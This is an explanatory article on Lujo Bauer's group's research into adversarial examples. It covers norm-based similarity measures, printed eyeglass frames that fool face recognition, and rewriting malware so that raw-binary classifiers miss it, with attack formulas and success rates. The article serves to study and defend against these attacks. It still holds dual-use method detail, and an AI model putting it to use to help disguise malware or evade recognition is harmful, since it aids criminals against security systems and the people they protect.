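# Lujo Bauer's research on real-world adversarial examples and the robustness of machine learning

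## Adversarial examples and the question Bauer's group asks

Lujo Bauer researches computer security at Carnegie Mellon University, where he is a professor of electrical and computer engineering and of computer science. His home page, *Lujo Bauer*, also lists him as co-director of the Future Enterprise Security Initiative at CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. He received his doctorate from Princeton in 2003 and later chaired the programmes of two leading security conferences, according to the University of Pittsburgh's short biography, *Lujo Bauer*. Much of his research is on usable security, which means protection that is practical for ordinary people, such as passwords they can remember but others can't guess, or access controls for the home. An older profile, SoS-VO's *Lujo Bauer*, mentions an interest in "narrowing the gap between a formal model and a practical, usable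 system", and his work on machine learning has a similar practical aim. His group asks whether an attacker can fool a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) in a practical setting without making anyone suspicious. He does nearly all of this work with others, most often Mahmood Sharif and Michael Reiter.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The alteration is called a perturbation. In an evasion attack, the attacker feeds such inputs to a trained model and does not tamper with its training data.

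How hard this is depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, she knows the model's structure and parameters, while in a black-box attack she can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, concedes in its taxonomy of attacks that the white-box assumption is very strong, but defends it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are harder but still feasible, since recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

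Researchers were already evading spam filters in 2004. The term "adversarial examples" came with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper that reached the ICLR conference in 2014. They posed the attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here x is an image, represented as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, and f is the classifier. The attacker picks a class l and looks for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier assign x + r to l. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so that x + r is still an image. Finding the exact minimum is generally infeasible when f is a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues used a numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error with respect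 to the label l. They adjusted the weight until the classifier assigned x + r to class l.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported adversarial examples for every network tested. Changes that are hard to see made AlexNet, an image-recognition network, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after it had classified the originals correctly. Random noise was much less effective. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a classifier right 51% of the time, while adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

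The examples also carried over from one model to another. Those built against a simple linear classifier caused a separate neural network to misclassify 48.1% of digits, while random noise of twice the size caused errors on only 5%. A black-box attacker can therefore build the attack on her own model and then use it against the target.

### Why small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 100 input values by a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, adds the products, and decides by whether the total is above zero. An attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the score, so all 100 add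 1.0. An input that scored −0.6 now scores +0.4 and changes class.

In general, the score grows by εmn, where ε is the change per input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the same 0.02 shifts the score by 100, and images have many thousands of inputs. Random noise shifts the score much less because most of the changes cancel. With random signs, the typical shift in the 100-input case is only about 0.1.

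Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel a small, fixed step in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with steps of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

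They also used the method for defence. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the model learns and trains it on them with the correct labels, which cut that error rate to 17.9%. Nobody checks each altered image. The procedure copies the original image's label, assuming that an image so close to the original shows the same thing, so the accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how "close" is defined.

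### Measuring closeness, and what people see

The usual measure is an Lp-norm, a formula for the size of the difference between an original x and an altered version x̂:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i-\hat{x}_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Three versions are most common. L0 counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. The perturbation in the 100-input example has an L0 size of 100, an L2 size of 0.2 and an L∞ size of 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred L∞ because digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision.

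Attackers and defenders soon worked with much larger limits and used them as a proxy for what a person would notice. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether this proxy is a good one. They start from a definition with three conditions: the model classifies the original image x correctly, it classifies the altered image x̂ differently, and the distance between the two is at most some threshold ε. The third condition is meant to ensure that x and x̂ look alike to people. This requires every altered image that looks like the original to fall within the threshold, because otherwise some attacks go unexamined. It also requires every image within the threshold to look like the original, because otherwise the definition includes images that people would also classify differently.

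Other researchers had already found counterexamples to the first implication. They slightly rotated or shifted pictures, and networks then labelled a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The original and altered pictures look almost the same to a person but are far apart by the norms. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each thumbnail had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of 1.

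For the second implication, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in total. Separate groups saw different versions of the pictures and chose which of ten labels fitted each one. They used labels rather than asking how similar two pictures were, since pictures can be similar in too many ways. If people who see only the altered version name a different object from people who see only the original, the two can't look alike. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network but not people, and the third saw images altered about as much, by the same norm, to mislead people too. For the digits, a team member made this last set by hand in a photo editor, checking the network's output while trying to change as few pixels as possible. For the photographs, an algorithm held the change to the norm's limit and made the picture's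 visual structure more or less like the original's.

| Norm and images | Size of change | People right: unaltered | People right: altered to fool the network | People right: altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, handwritten digits | 4.9% of pixels on average for the network, 4.5% for people | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, small photographs | distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, small photographs | 0.1 per colour value | 91% | 79% | 36% |

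People labeled only 3% of the altered digits correctly. Guessing at random among the ten labels would give 10%, so they were reading a different digit, and they reported high confidence in their answers. This can happen because L0 doesn't limit how much each pixel changes, and it doesn't take many pixels to turn a 3 into an 8.

The photographs are weaker evidence. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted L2 limit in the literature, so they chose 6, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 0.11. At the L∞ limit of 0.1, even the alterations that were supposed to go unnoticed lowered people's accuracy by 12 points. The authors grant that lower limits might rule out the misleading images, but might also rule out successful attacks. They claim that the limits permit images that no longer resemble the original, whether or not a given algorithm produces them. They do not claim that earlier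 researchers' adversarial examples were visibly altered.

Later experiments that asked people different questions had compatible results. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people picked the five images closest to a source, and on average their picks differed in more than one place from a ranking by L1, the sum of all the changes. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) examined differences that people can only just notice. No pixel norm matched human judgement of these differences, and the 3-norm came closest, though with a lot of scatter.

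The example of a picture shifted sideways by one pixel suggests that a better threshold would not fix the problem with the norms, because a threshold strict enough to exclude a changed digit also excludes a harmless shift. In a black image of 28 by 28 pixels, a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall can represent the digit 1. Hardly anyone would notice if the stroke moved one pixel to the right, but 20 pixels along one edge would change from white to black and 20 along the other from black to white. The L0 distance is 40 pixels, or 5.1% of the image, the L2 distance is about 6.3, and the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. To count the shifted picture as similar under L∞, a defender has to set the threshold at 1, which admits every image. Under L0, she has to allow changes to 5.1% of the pixels, although changing an average of 4.5% was enough to make people misread nearly every digit.

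### What a norm limit is good for

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the model's answer. Randomised smoothing, which takes a model's most likely answer under random noise, provides this guarantee for changes measured in L2. Such a guarantee can be correct and still not cover the shifted stroke, which lies 6.3 away. Defences without a guarantee have the same limitation. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that models hardened against L∞ changes stay vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

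Widening the limit causes a different problem. Adversarial training gives every input within the limit the original's label, so if the limit is wide enough to include a 3 that has been changed into an 8, the model learns to label the 8 as a 3. Sharif and colleagues warn that defenders may poison their own networks this way.

There is still a decent case for keeping norm limits as a test. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls norms convenient to implement and to study mathematically, though the same slides show that under L0, L1 and L2 a digit of another class can be closer to the original than a noisy copy is. Fixed limits also let researchers compare defences by the same standard. IEEE's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an overview of the field, lists the size of perturbation among the things a test of robustness has to specify. A stated limit also makes a defence refutable,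 because a single misclassified input within the limit is enough to refute it. This matters because published defences have often failed; according to NIST, one group of researchers circumvented 13 of them. Researchers still work within such limits, as in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026).

If changes too small for anyone to see can fool a model, the model has a real defect. But passing this test shows only that a model resists one family of changes, and an attacker can use another.

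Replacing the norms has proved difficult. Sharif and colleagues examined SSIM, a score of structural similarity with a maximum of 1, and found that it can rate similar-looking images low and different ones high. The slightly transformed horse scored only 0.36 against its original, while a portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95. Combining measures doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Requiring an image to pass every test still excludes harmless shifts if any one test excludes them, and requiring it to pass only one still admits changed digits if any one test admits them. They advised running studies with people alongside whatever metric one uses. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported such a study for LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal responses to two images, and found that it tracked fairly well how visible several kinds of attack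 were to people.

### What the practical question adds

Even a perfect measure of visual similarity would not answer Bauer's question. CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), a summary of a project he ran with Reiter and Matt Fredrikson, describes the aim as measuring how far "practically realizable, inconspicuous attacks" can evade a neural network. An Lp-norm doesn't express either of these constraints on the attacker.

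An attack is realizable only if it works through the part of the input the attacker controls. Someone standing in front of a camera can change what she wears, but not the image the camera records. The printed eyeglass frames that Bauer's group used against face recognition covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the face image, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). Someone disguising a malicious program can change its bytes, but only in ways that keep it working.

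In the physical world, a camera must also pick up the altered object under real light and from changing angles, and people nearby must not recognize it as an attack. The change can be invisible, but *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) also counts visible changes that don't arouse suspicion. Brightly patterned glasses are easy to see and may exceed any sensible L∞ limit, but they can seem unsuspicious because people commonly wear glasses. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling studies didn't measure whether changes look suspicious. They write that, for a disguised traveller at an airport, one would need to know whether an observer can reliably tell attackers from everyone else.

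Attackers outside the laboratory seem to have drawn the same distinction. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing optimal perturbations. Blurring part of a page can change many pixels substantially, but a hurried customer may still mistake the page for her bank's.

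## Eyeglasses that fool face recognition

A change too small to see in a digital photograph usually disappears when someone prints the photograph and takes a picture of the print. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter measured this problem. They first attacked a network that recognised 2,622 celebrities, using only digital images and allowing changes to any pixel of the face. Every attempt succeeded, both at dodging, where the system mistakes the attacker for anyone else, and at impersonation, where it mistakes her for a specific person. The average change was 1.7 per pixel, probably too little to notice. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. An attacker also could not apply such a faint, shapeless pattern to a real face.

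The group therefore changed only a pair of eyeglass frames, whose colours they could alter as strongly as they liked. Such frames are easy to make, and a wearer whom the system fails to recognise can plausibly blame chance. Even with this restriction, all dodging attempts succeeded in digital tests, as did 92 to 100% of impersonation attempts, depending on the network.

### Designing a pattern that survives printing

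To find the colours for an impersonation, the group minimised a sum of three terms:

$$\min_r \; \sum_{x\in X} L\big(f(x+r),t\big) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

Here r is the pattern on the frames, X is a set of photographs of the attacker, and x + r is one of those photographs with the frames drawn on it.

L is the classification loss, which is low when the network f gives the target t a high probability. Earlier attacks minimised it for a single image. Two photographs of the same face always differ slightly, so the group summed the loss over the whole set of photographs and looked for one pattern that worked on all of them. For dodging, the attacker instead maximises the loss for her own identity.

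TV, or total variation, measures how abruptly the pattern changes from one pixel to the next:

$$TV(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel in a black-and-white checkerboard adds √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, to the total. A pixel in a gradual fade, with steps of 0.01 in both directions, adds only about 0.014. Cameras don't capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately, so an attack that depends on them is likely to fail. Smooth patches of colour also look more natural.

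NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For a single pixel p̂ it is

$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

where P is a set of printable colours. If the pixel matches any one of them exactly, one factor is zero and so is the whole product. If it is far from all of them, the product is large. The score for a pattern is the sum over its pixels. To find P, the group printed a large palette, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to 30 representative ones. Printers also shift the colours they can produce, so the group recorded which colour came out for each colour requested, and then requested whichever one would come out closest to the design.

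The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. The group used 0.15 and 0.25, which worked, but could not try many other values. The search started from frames in one solid colour and adjusted them up to 300 times, each time in the direction that lowered the sum. At every step the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, because real glasses move on the nose. With about 30 photographs, a full run could take 4.4 hours on a laptop.

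### The physical test

Dodging only makes sense against a system that would otherwise recognise the attacker, so the group trained two more networks, one to recognise ten people (five from the laboratory and five celebrities) and one to recognise 143 (three of the authors and 140 celebrities). Both were right about 97% of the time on ordinary photographs. Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer wore the glasses; Reiter lived too far away to take part.

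They printed the patterns on glossy photo paper, at about $0.22 each, and fixed them to real frames. Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved the head slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. The frames covered about 6% of the image. None of Sharif's photographs in frames this size fooled the ten-person network, so he needed larger frames that covered 10%. The researchers suspect that this was because he was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

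| Wearer | People the network knows | Dodging | Impersonation target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Bhagavatula | 10 | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Sharif (larger frames) | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Bauer | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Bhagavatula | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
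| Sharif | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column assumes that operators take a common precaution and accept the network's answer only if its probability exceeds a threshold. The group set this threshold at 0.85 for the small network and 0.90 for the large one. At these settings, the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine users and wrongly accepted almost nobody who wasn't trying to cheat.

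The paper gives no overall impersonation rate. The simple average of its six results is about 68% without the threshold and 54% with it, but neither figure is typical, because four of the impersonations worked at least 87% of the time and the other two about one time in six. Bauer and his coauthors suspect that some targets are especially hard for some wearers to impersonate. They say one success in six may be enough to get past a door that allows unlimited attempts, though not one that locks after a few.

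### Tests that stayed on the computer

The paper also describes two attacks that the group never tried with real objects. One was on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, which the group trained on the same ten people. In this black-box attack, the group could see only the service's three most likely names for each image, with confidence scores. The program started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses, drawn on the attacker's photograph, and kept adjusting them toward whichever had brought the target closest to first place. If the target wasn't among the three names, the program impersonated someone who was, which could bring the target into the top three. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, with an average of 25 to 134 queries, so a limit on queries would have to be very strict to stop the attack. Because the glasses were only digital, the program didn't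 need to make their colours smooth enough for a camera to capture.

The other attack was meant to stop the Viola-Jones detector, then the most popular program for locating faces in pictures, from finding a face at all. Altering only the face worked on 19 of 20 photographs, but the average change of about 16 per pixel was noticeable. When the group added accessories such as a blond wig, a winter hat or bright contact lenses before altering the image, the attack worked on all 20 with an average change of 3. This smaller change is harder to see, but it is also far below the error that printing introduces, so the result is little evidence of whether the disguise would work in front of a camera.

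### Learning what real glasses look like

In 2016 the group had not tested whether people would notice the glasses, and their method required a new design for every wearer. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2017), an early version of their next paper, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues conceded that the first paper had only "conjectured that attacks could be made inconspicuous". They address both problems in the final version, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019).

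There is no formula for what makes eyeglasses inconspicuous. The group tried rules such as symmetrical or repeating patterns with little success, so it turned to examples. It collected 26,520 pictures from web searches for eyeglasses and discarded those that showed cups, logos or people wearing the glasses. It transferred the patterns from the remaining 8,340 onto frames of a single shape.

An adversarial generative net uses these patterns to train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into new designs. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's designs from real ones, and the generator learns to defeat it. Up to this point the method is an ordinary generative adversarial network, a standard way to produce realistic images. The group's addition was to train the generator to fool a face recogniser as well. The generator G minimises

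$$\sum_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\;-\;\kappa\sum_{z} Loss_F\big(x+G(z)\big)$$

where z is a list of random numbers and D is the discriminator's score, close to 1 for a design that looks real. The first sum falls as the designs become more realistic. For impersonation, Loss_F is the probability of the target minus the probabilities of everyone else. If the recogniser gives the target 0.2, Loss_F is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and if it gives her 0.9, Loss_F is 0.8. The minus sign in front of the second sum means that the generator is rewarded for raising this number. In practice, the program calculated how each goal would change the generator, put the two changes on the same scale, and gave realism a quarter of the weight.

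The group showed 301 participants flat pictures of frames and asked whether each was a real design or made by an algorithm. Participants marked 61% of the real designs as real, compared with 45% of the new designs made for physical use and 34% of those from the 2016 method. The most convincing 14% of the new physical designs did as well as the better half of the real ones, so an attacker with many designs to choose from can pick one that is more convincing than average. But *Adversarial Generative Nets* had defined an inconspicuous attack as one unlikely to arouse suspicion in the place where the camera sees it. The study did not test this directly, because participants judged patterns on a screen rather than watching someone walk past, as a guard would, and a person can think a pair of glasses ugly or artificial without suspecting an attack.

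The new method also worked against a detector, a separate network that the group trained to spot attacks from the recogniser's internal signals. In a test on 20 new people, the detector made no mistakes. Once the generator was trained against it, dodging still succeeded every time on the computer, and impersonation succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts. The resulting designs looked less realistic, with participants marking 43% of them as real, compared with 49% of those made without the detector.

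Other experiments tried to avoid the need for a new design for each wearer. After training on photographs of 100 people, the group could pick ten pairs of glasses that between them let over 90% of the remaining people dodge recognition. This test was also digital.

### Why the old method scored 31% the second time

For the physical test, the group filmed the same three authors wearing 3D-printed eyeglass frames and moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. They ran the video frames through four networks, two based on VGG, the network used in the 2016 experiments, and two on the more compact OpenFace. The new glasses dodged recognition in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. For impersonation, Sharif and colleagues report 70% for the new method and 31% for the old one, although the individual results in their table average about 68%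 for the new method.

The 31% is far below the 68% average from 2016 because the test was harder. Ordinary glasses sometimes confused the new networks, so the group had trained them on extra photographs with glasses added. The wearers also moved their heads more, and most of the targets were different. Much of the drop came from Sharif, whose four impersonations with the old method all scored zero.

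The choice of targets favoured the new method. When an impersonation failed, mainly because the design used colours too extreme to print, the group drew another target at random. It went through 22 targets to get the twelve reported cases. If the ten abandoned targets count as complete failures, the new method's average falls to about 37%. The old method's rate on those ten is unknown, so the comparison between the methods may still hold, but 70% overestimates an attacker's chance of impersonating a target she can't choose.

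### What three wearers can show

The physical tests used three people in a windowless room, which is limited evidence about face recognition in general. Bauer and his coauthors wrote in 2016 that they had tested a narrower range of conditions than an attacker would meet in practice. They thought the results were relevant to cameras inside buildings, but noted that someone on a street may be unable to control the lighting or her distance from the camera.

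The follow-up tested the glasses under more varied conditions but did not widen the group of wearers. Head angles varied about as much as they do between random photographs of celebrities. In a separate test, a lamp varied the light from about that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, and the glasses still succeeded in 96% of dodging images and 61% of impersonation images. When the researchers left changes of light out of the training, one wearer's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. Against the VGG networks, turning the head ten degrees away from the camera roughly halved the odds of success. The tests never varied pose and light together, and the wearers always stood at the same distance.

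These experiments are good evidence that the weakness exists in the physical world, since a few reliable successes are enough to establish that, but they give little indication of how often an attack would work for people who weren't tested. They also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's internals. When the group ran the successful dodging images through a network of the other type, between 20% and 52% of them still worked.

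### Tests on newer systems

Other researchers have since attacked face recognition with stickers, masks and projected light, as the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes. Biometric Update reported in 2022 that, in a test with a security camera, a face recognition system matched 3.34% of the people wearing a patterned face mask, compared with at least 83.34% of people in other masks. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) tested a forehead patch on ten people and found that it also worked against FaceNet, a recogniser the designers had not used to make it.

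The broadest recent test is less encouraging for attackers. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed stripes and chevrons that people can paint on their own faces in five to ten minutes. They tested the patterns against ten face recognition systems, first using an image generator to add the paint to existing photographs, and then using 1,120 photographs of 20 real people. The best pattern cut average accuracy to 26% in the generated images but only to 80% on real faces. The systems were 99.5% accurate without paint and 95% accurate with a random pattern.

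The models behind these averages differed widely. On real faces, the best pattern brought two versions of FaceNet down to 49% and 55%, while three recognisers built on transformers, a newer type of network, stayed between 91% and 94%. The researchers had designed the pattern using one of those three. So results on FaceNet, such as those for the forehead patch, may be weak evidence about newer systems.

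Even so, the face-paint study doesn't show that newer systems would resist the eyeglasses. Its patterns were the same for everyone, whereas Bauer's group made each pair of glasses for one wearer and one known network. The photographs were also sharp and evenly lit, which helps the recogniser. Borsukiewicz and colleagues expect the paint to work better where a system searches a very large number of faces, and several participants couldn't unlock their phones while wearing it. None of these studies repeated the 2016 experiment, with glasses made for a particular wearer, against a current transformer.

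A much larger project with a different aim has also shown a gap between simulation and practice. Bill Swearingen, the founder of a security company, spent a year on noRecognition, a program that finds patterns by trial and error, and ran 31 million tests, according to Bitdefender. The patterns go on clothes and cars and are meant to stop surveillance software from detecting people or vehicles, so they resemble the group's attack on face detection more than its eyeglasses. Fast Company Middle East reports that the clothing is supposed to confuse 11 computer-vision models. In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen had a patterned Toyota Yaris driven past a surveillance camera. TechSpot quotes him as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective", but the demonstration involved only one car and one camera, and did not test the patterns on a face. Paganini (2026),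 in *Project noRecognition*, calls the project's results promising but reports "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that people should trust such clothing. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he says that even a well-tested design may stop working when the software changes. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) had already warned that researchers' broad public claims could endanger people who rely on these tools to avoid detection. These people need a much higher success rate than an intruder does. An intruder can try again to get through a door after five failures, but a protester is identified if the cameras recognise them in just one of six photographs.

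## Attacking and defending malware classifiers

A disguised malicious program has to keep working, but its appearance doesn't matter because nobody reads its bytes. A keylogger, which secretly records what people type, is useless to an attacker if the disguise stops it from recording. Lucas, Sharif, Bauer and colleagues consider keeping the program working arguably harder than keeping an altered image inconspicuous (*Malware Makeover*, 2019; final version 2021).

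### How a classifier reads a program

Antivirus software can run a program in isolation and watch what it does (dynamic analysis), or inspect the file without running it (static analysis). A raw-binary malware classifier is a static detector whose only input is the file's bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. It learns its own features from labelled examples and estimates the probability that the program is malicious. It does about as well as other machine-learning detectors, which use features that experts pick by hand, such as the system functions a program calls.

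The group's main test case is MalConv, one of the first neural networks of this kind. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that reads up to 2 MB of a file. It first turns each byte into eight numbers learned during training, because byte values are codes, not quantities. On Intel-type processors, for example, 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal". MalConv then scans the file in windows of 500 bytes, compares each window with 128 learned patterns, and combines the results into one probability.

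For *Malware Makeover*, the group trained MalConv and a similar network, AvastNet, on VTFeed, a collection of 278,316 Windows programs. Both correctly classified about 98.5% of programs not used in training. Antivirus vendors tolerate very few false alarms, so the group also set a threshold at which only 0.1% of harmless programs were flagged. MalConv still detected 96% of the malware. Programs encountered in practice are probably harder to classify, because VTFeed leaves out doubtful cases and contains only programs that either none of 68 antivirus products had flagged or about 40 or more had.

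An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly and still have a recognizable picture, but changing a single byte of a program from 116 to 117 may reverse one of the program's decisions. She can calculate how to change the eight numbers MalConv uses to represent a byte so that the file looks more harmless, but usually no byte corresponds to the resulting numbers. Inserting bytes can also break the program, because instructions refer to other places in the file by position. Lucas, Pai and colleagues write in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023) that changing a single byte without taking account of the others would probably make the whole program useless.

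### Rewriting a program to look harmless

Earlier attacks got around this by adding bytes that the program never runs. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) put them at the end of the file and evaded MalConv up to 60% of the time. A stronger attack of the same type succeeded at least 98% of the time in the group's tests, but a defender can counter it by blanking out the parts of a file that contain no instructions.

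*Malware Makeover* changed the instructions themselves. Security engineers already had techniques for rewriting a finished program into a different one that behaves the same way, which they used to protect software from other attacks. The group's method searches among such rewrites and keeps those that lower the classifier's estimate that the program is malicious. Some rewrites change instructions in place, and others move pieces of code elsewhere in the file. The eyeglass search only penalised hard-to-print colours, but this search excludes any rewrite not designed to preserve behaviour, because a broken program is useless to the attacker.

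The group attacked MalConv, AvastNet and Endgame (a public model much like MalConv), using 100 malicious programs for each. Even with 200 random rewrites of each program, at most four of the 100 got past any one model. When the attacker used knowledge of the model to choose the rewrites, moving code fooled each model on at least 92% of the programs, and the strongest variants came close to 100%. In-place changes alone fooled a model on at most 52% of them.

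In the black-box test, where the attacker saw only the model's probability for each file, the attack worked on 95% of programs against MalConv, 92% against AvastNet and 59% against Endgame. A program counted as a success if any of three attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 92%, 87% and 56% of the time.

The researchers checked whether rewritten programs still behaved the same. They used ten harmless ones by hand, including Python and a text-search tool. A rewritten stress-testing tool still passed its own tests, and ten rewritten pieces of malware, run in a sandbox, each tried to reach the same files, network addresses and system settings as before. The sample was small, and the 2023 paper later reported a bug in the rewriting code that may have broken some programs. After fixing it, the group saw no noticeable drop in the attack's success.

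### What the 85% covers

In a separate test, the group took 95 malicious programs from another source, rewrote them to fool its own models, and submitted the successful versions to VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from 68 commercial antivirus products. In the paper's best-known result, one popular product, whose vendor advertises its use of machine learning, classified 85% of the programs from one variant of the attack as harmless. The group hadn't designed the rewrites to fool any of the products on the service.

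The results for all 68 products are less dramatic. Typically, 55 of them flagged the original program, 43 flagged a randomly rewritten version, and 33 to 36 flagged a version from the guided attack. Random rewriting alone therefore accounted for more than half of the drop, presumably because some products look for fixed signatures. Among the 15 vendors that advertised machine learning, the typical number of detections fell from 12 to between 7 and 9. Packing, an older disguise that compresses the program, raised detections among all 68 products to 59.

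The 85% figure describes one product and one variant of the attack, in a test that is now several years old. About half of the products still caught the typical disguised program. The figure also covers only verdicts on submitted files. A product on someone's computer may get another chance to catch the program when it runs, and the attack doesn't hide the program's behaviour.

### Training on disguised programs

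Adversarial training was an obvious defence, but *Malware Makeover* had ruled it out as too slow. An in-place attack took 4,424 seconds per program on average, and one pass through the training data needed 55,000 batches of four attacked programs each. Running those attacks one after another would take about 31 years.

By 2023 the group had made adversarial training feasible. Lucas and colleagues sped up the attack code, ran it on more than 140 parallel workers, and trained on weaker attacks that stopped after at most ten rounds instead of 200. A pass through the data now took between one and ten days. They trained MalConv against three attacks, which moved code, changed instructions in place, or appended bytes. Then they attacked the hardened models at full strength, with complete knowledge of the new parameters, which is a much better test than replaying examples made for the old model.

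| Model | Moving code | In-place changes | Appended bytes | Malware caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MalConv | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Separate models, each trained on the attack in question (best results) | 5% | 6% | 30% | 90–95% |
| One model trained on all three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

The middle columns show how often each attack succeeded. The single combined model is more useful to a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming, but it misses about 9% of ordinary malware, compared with 4% for the original. That increase matters because most malware an antivirus product encounters won't use one of these attacks.

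Training against one kind of attack gave some protection against others. Training against moved code reduced the success of in-place changes from 26% to about 15%, and of appended bytes from 84% to about 65%. Training against in-place changes protected much less against the other two. On a separate collection of attacks that it had never seen, the combined model classified 49% of the altered programs correctly, up from 23% for the original model.

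The training examples had to be evasive. Training on randomly moved code only reduced that attack's success from 90% to 78%, and random in-place changes gave no protection. But the examples could be weaker than the attacks the model would later face. Models trained on versions of programs enlarged by 1% also resisted versions enlarged by 5%. Training on larger appended blocks was harmful, lowering one model's detection rate from 96% to 17%.

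All of this assumes an attacker who knows the model perfectly but uses only known ways of rewriting programs. Bauer has described the first step in securing new machine-learning technologies as determining the threat model, meaning what an attacker wants, knows and can do, according to SoS-VO's *Researchers Develop Adversarial Training Methods to Improve Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection Software*. The figures in the table could be much too optimistic under a different threat model, such as one where the attacker has a new way of rewriting programs.

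### From months to hours

Most of the computing went into making sure the attacked programs still ran. But a static classifier never runs them, so a training example doesn't have to be a working program. The 2023 paper had already tried a shortcut called Greedy-training, which finds the bytes that most influence the model's output and overwrites them with the most misleading values, whether or not the program still works. It was fast and gave some protection against all three attacks, but the detection rate fell to 86%.

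Lucas, Lin and colleagues improved the shortcut in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024) and called the result GreedyBlock-training. The new examples stay closer to ordinary programs, which protects accuracy, and imitate the real attacks better. The training also discourages the model from giving too much weight to a few bytes. It produced models that were on average 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on unaltered programs than those from the earlier methods, with 91% less computation. The researchers estimated that training the best of the earlier models would have taken about 174 days on a single processor.

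In this case, the gain in speed did not reduce accuracy. The paper reports models that cut the strongest attack's success rate from as much as 100% to under 20% and still catch over 95% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. To gain that speed, the group gave up training on real attacks. It did test the finished models against real attacks, but only of the same three types.

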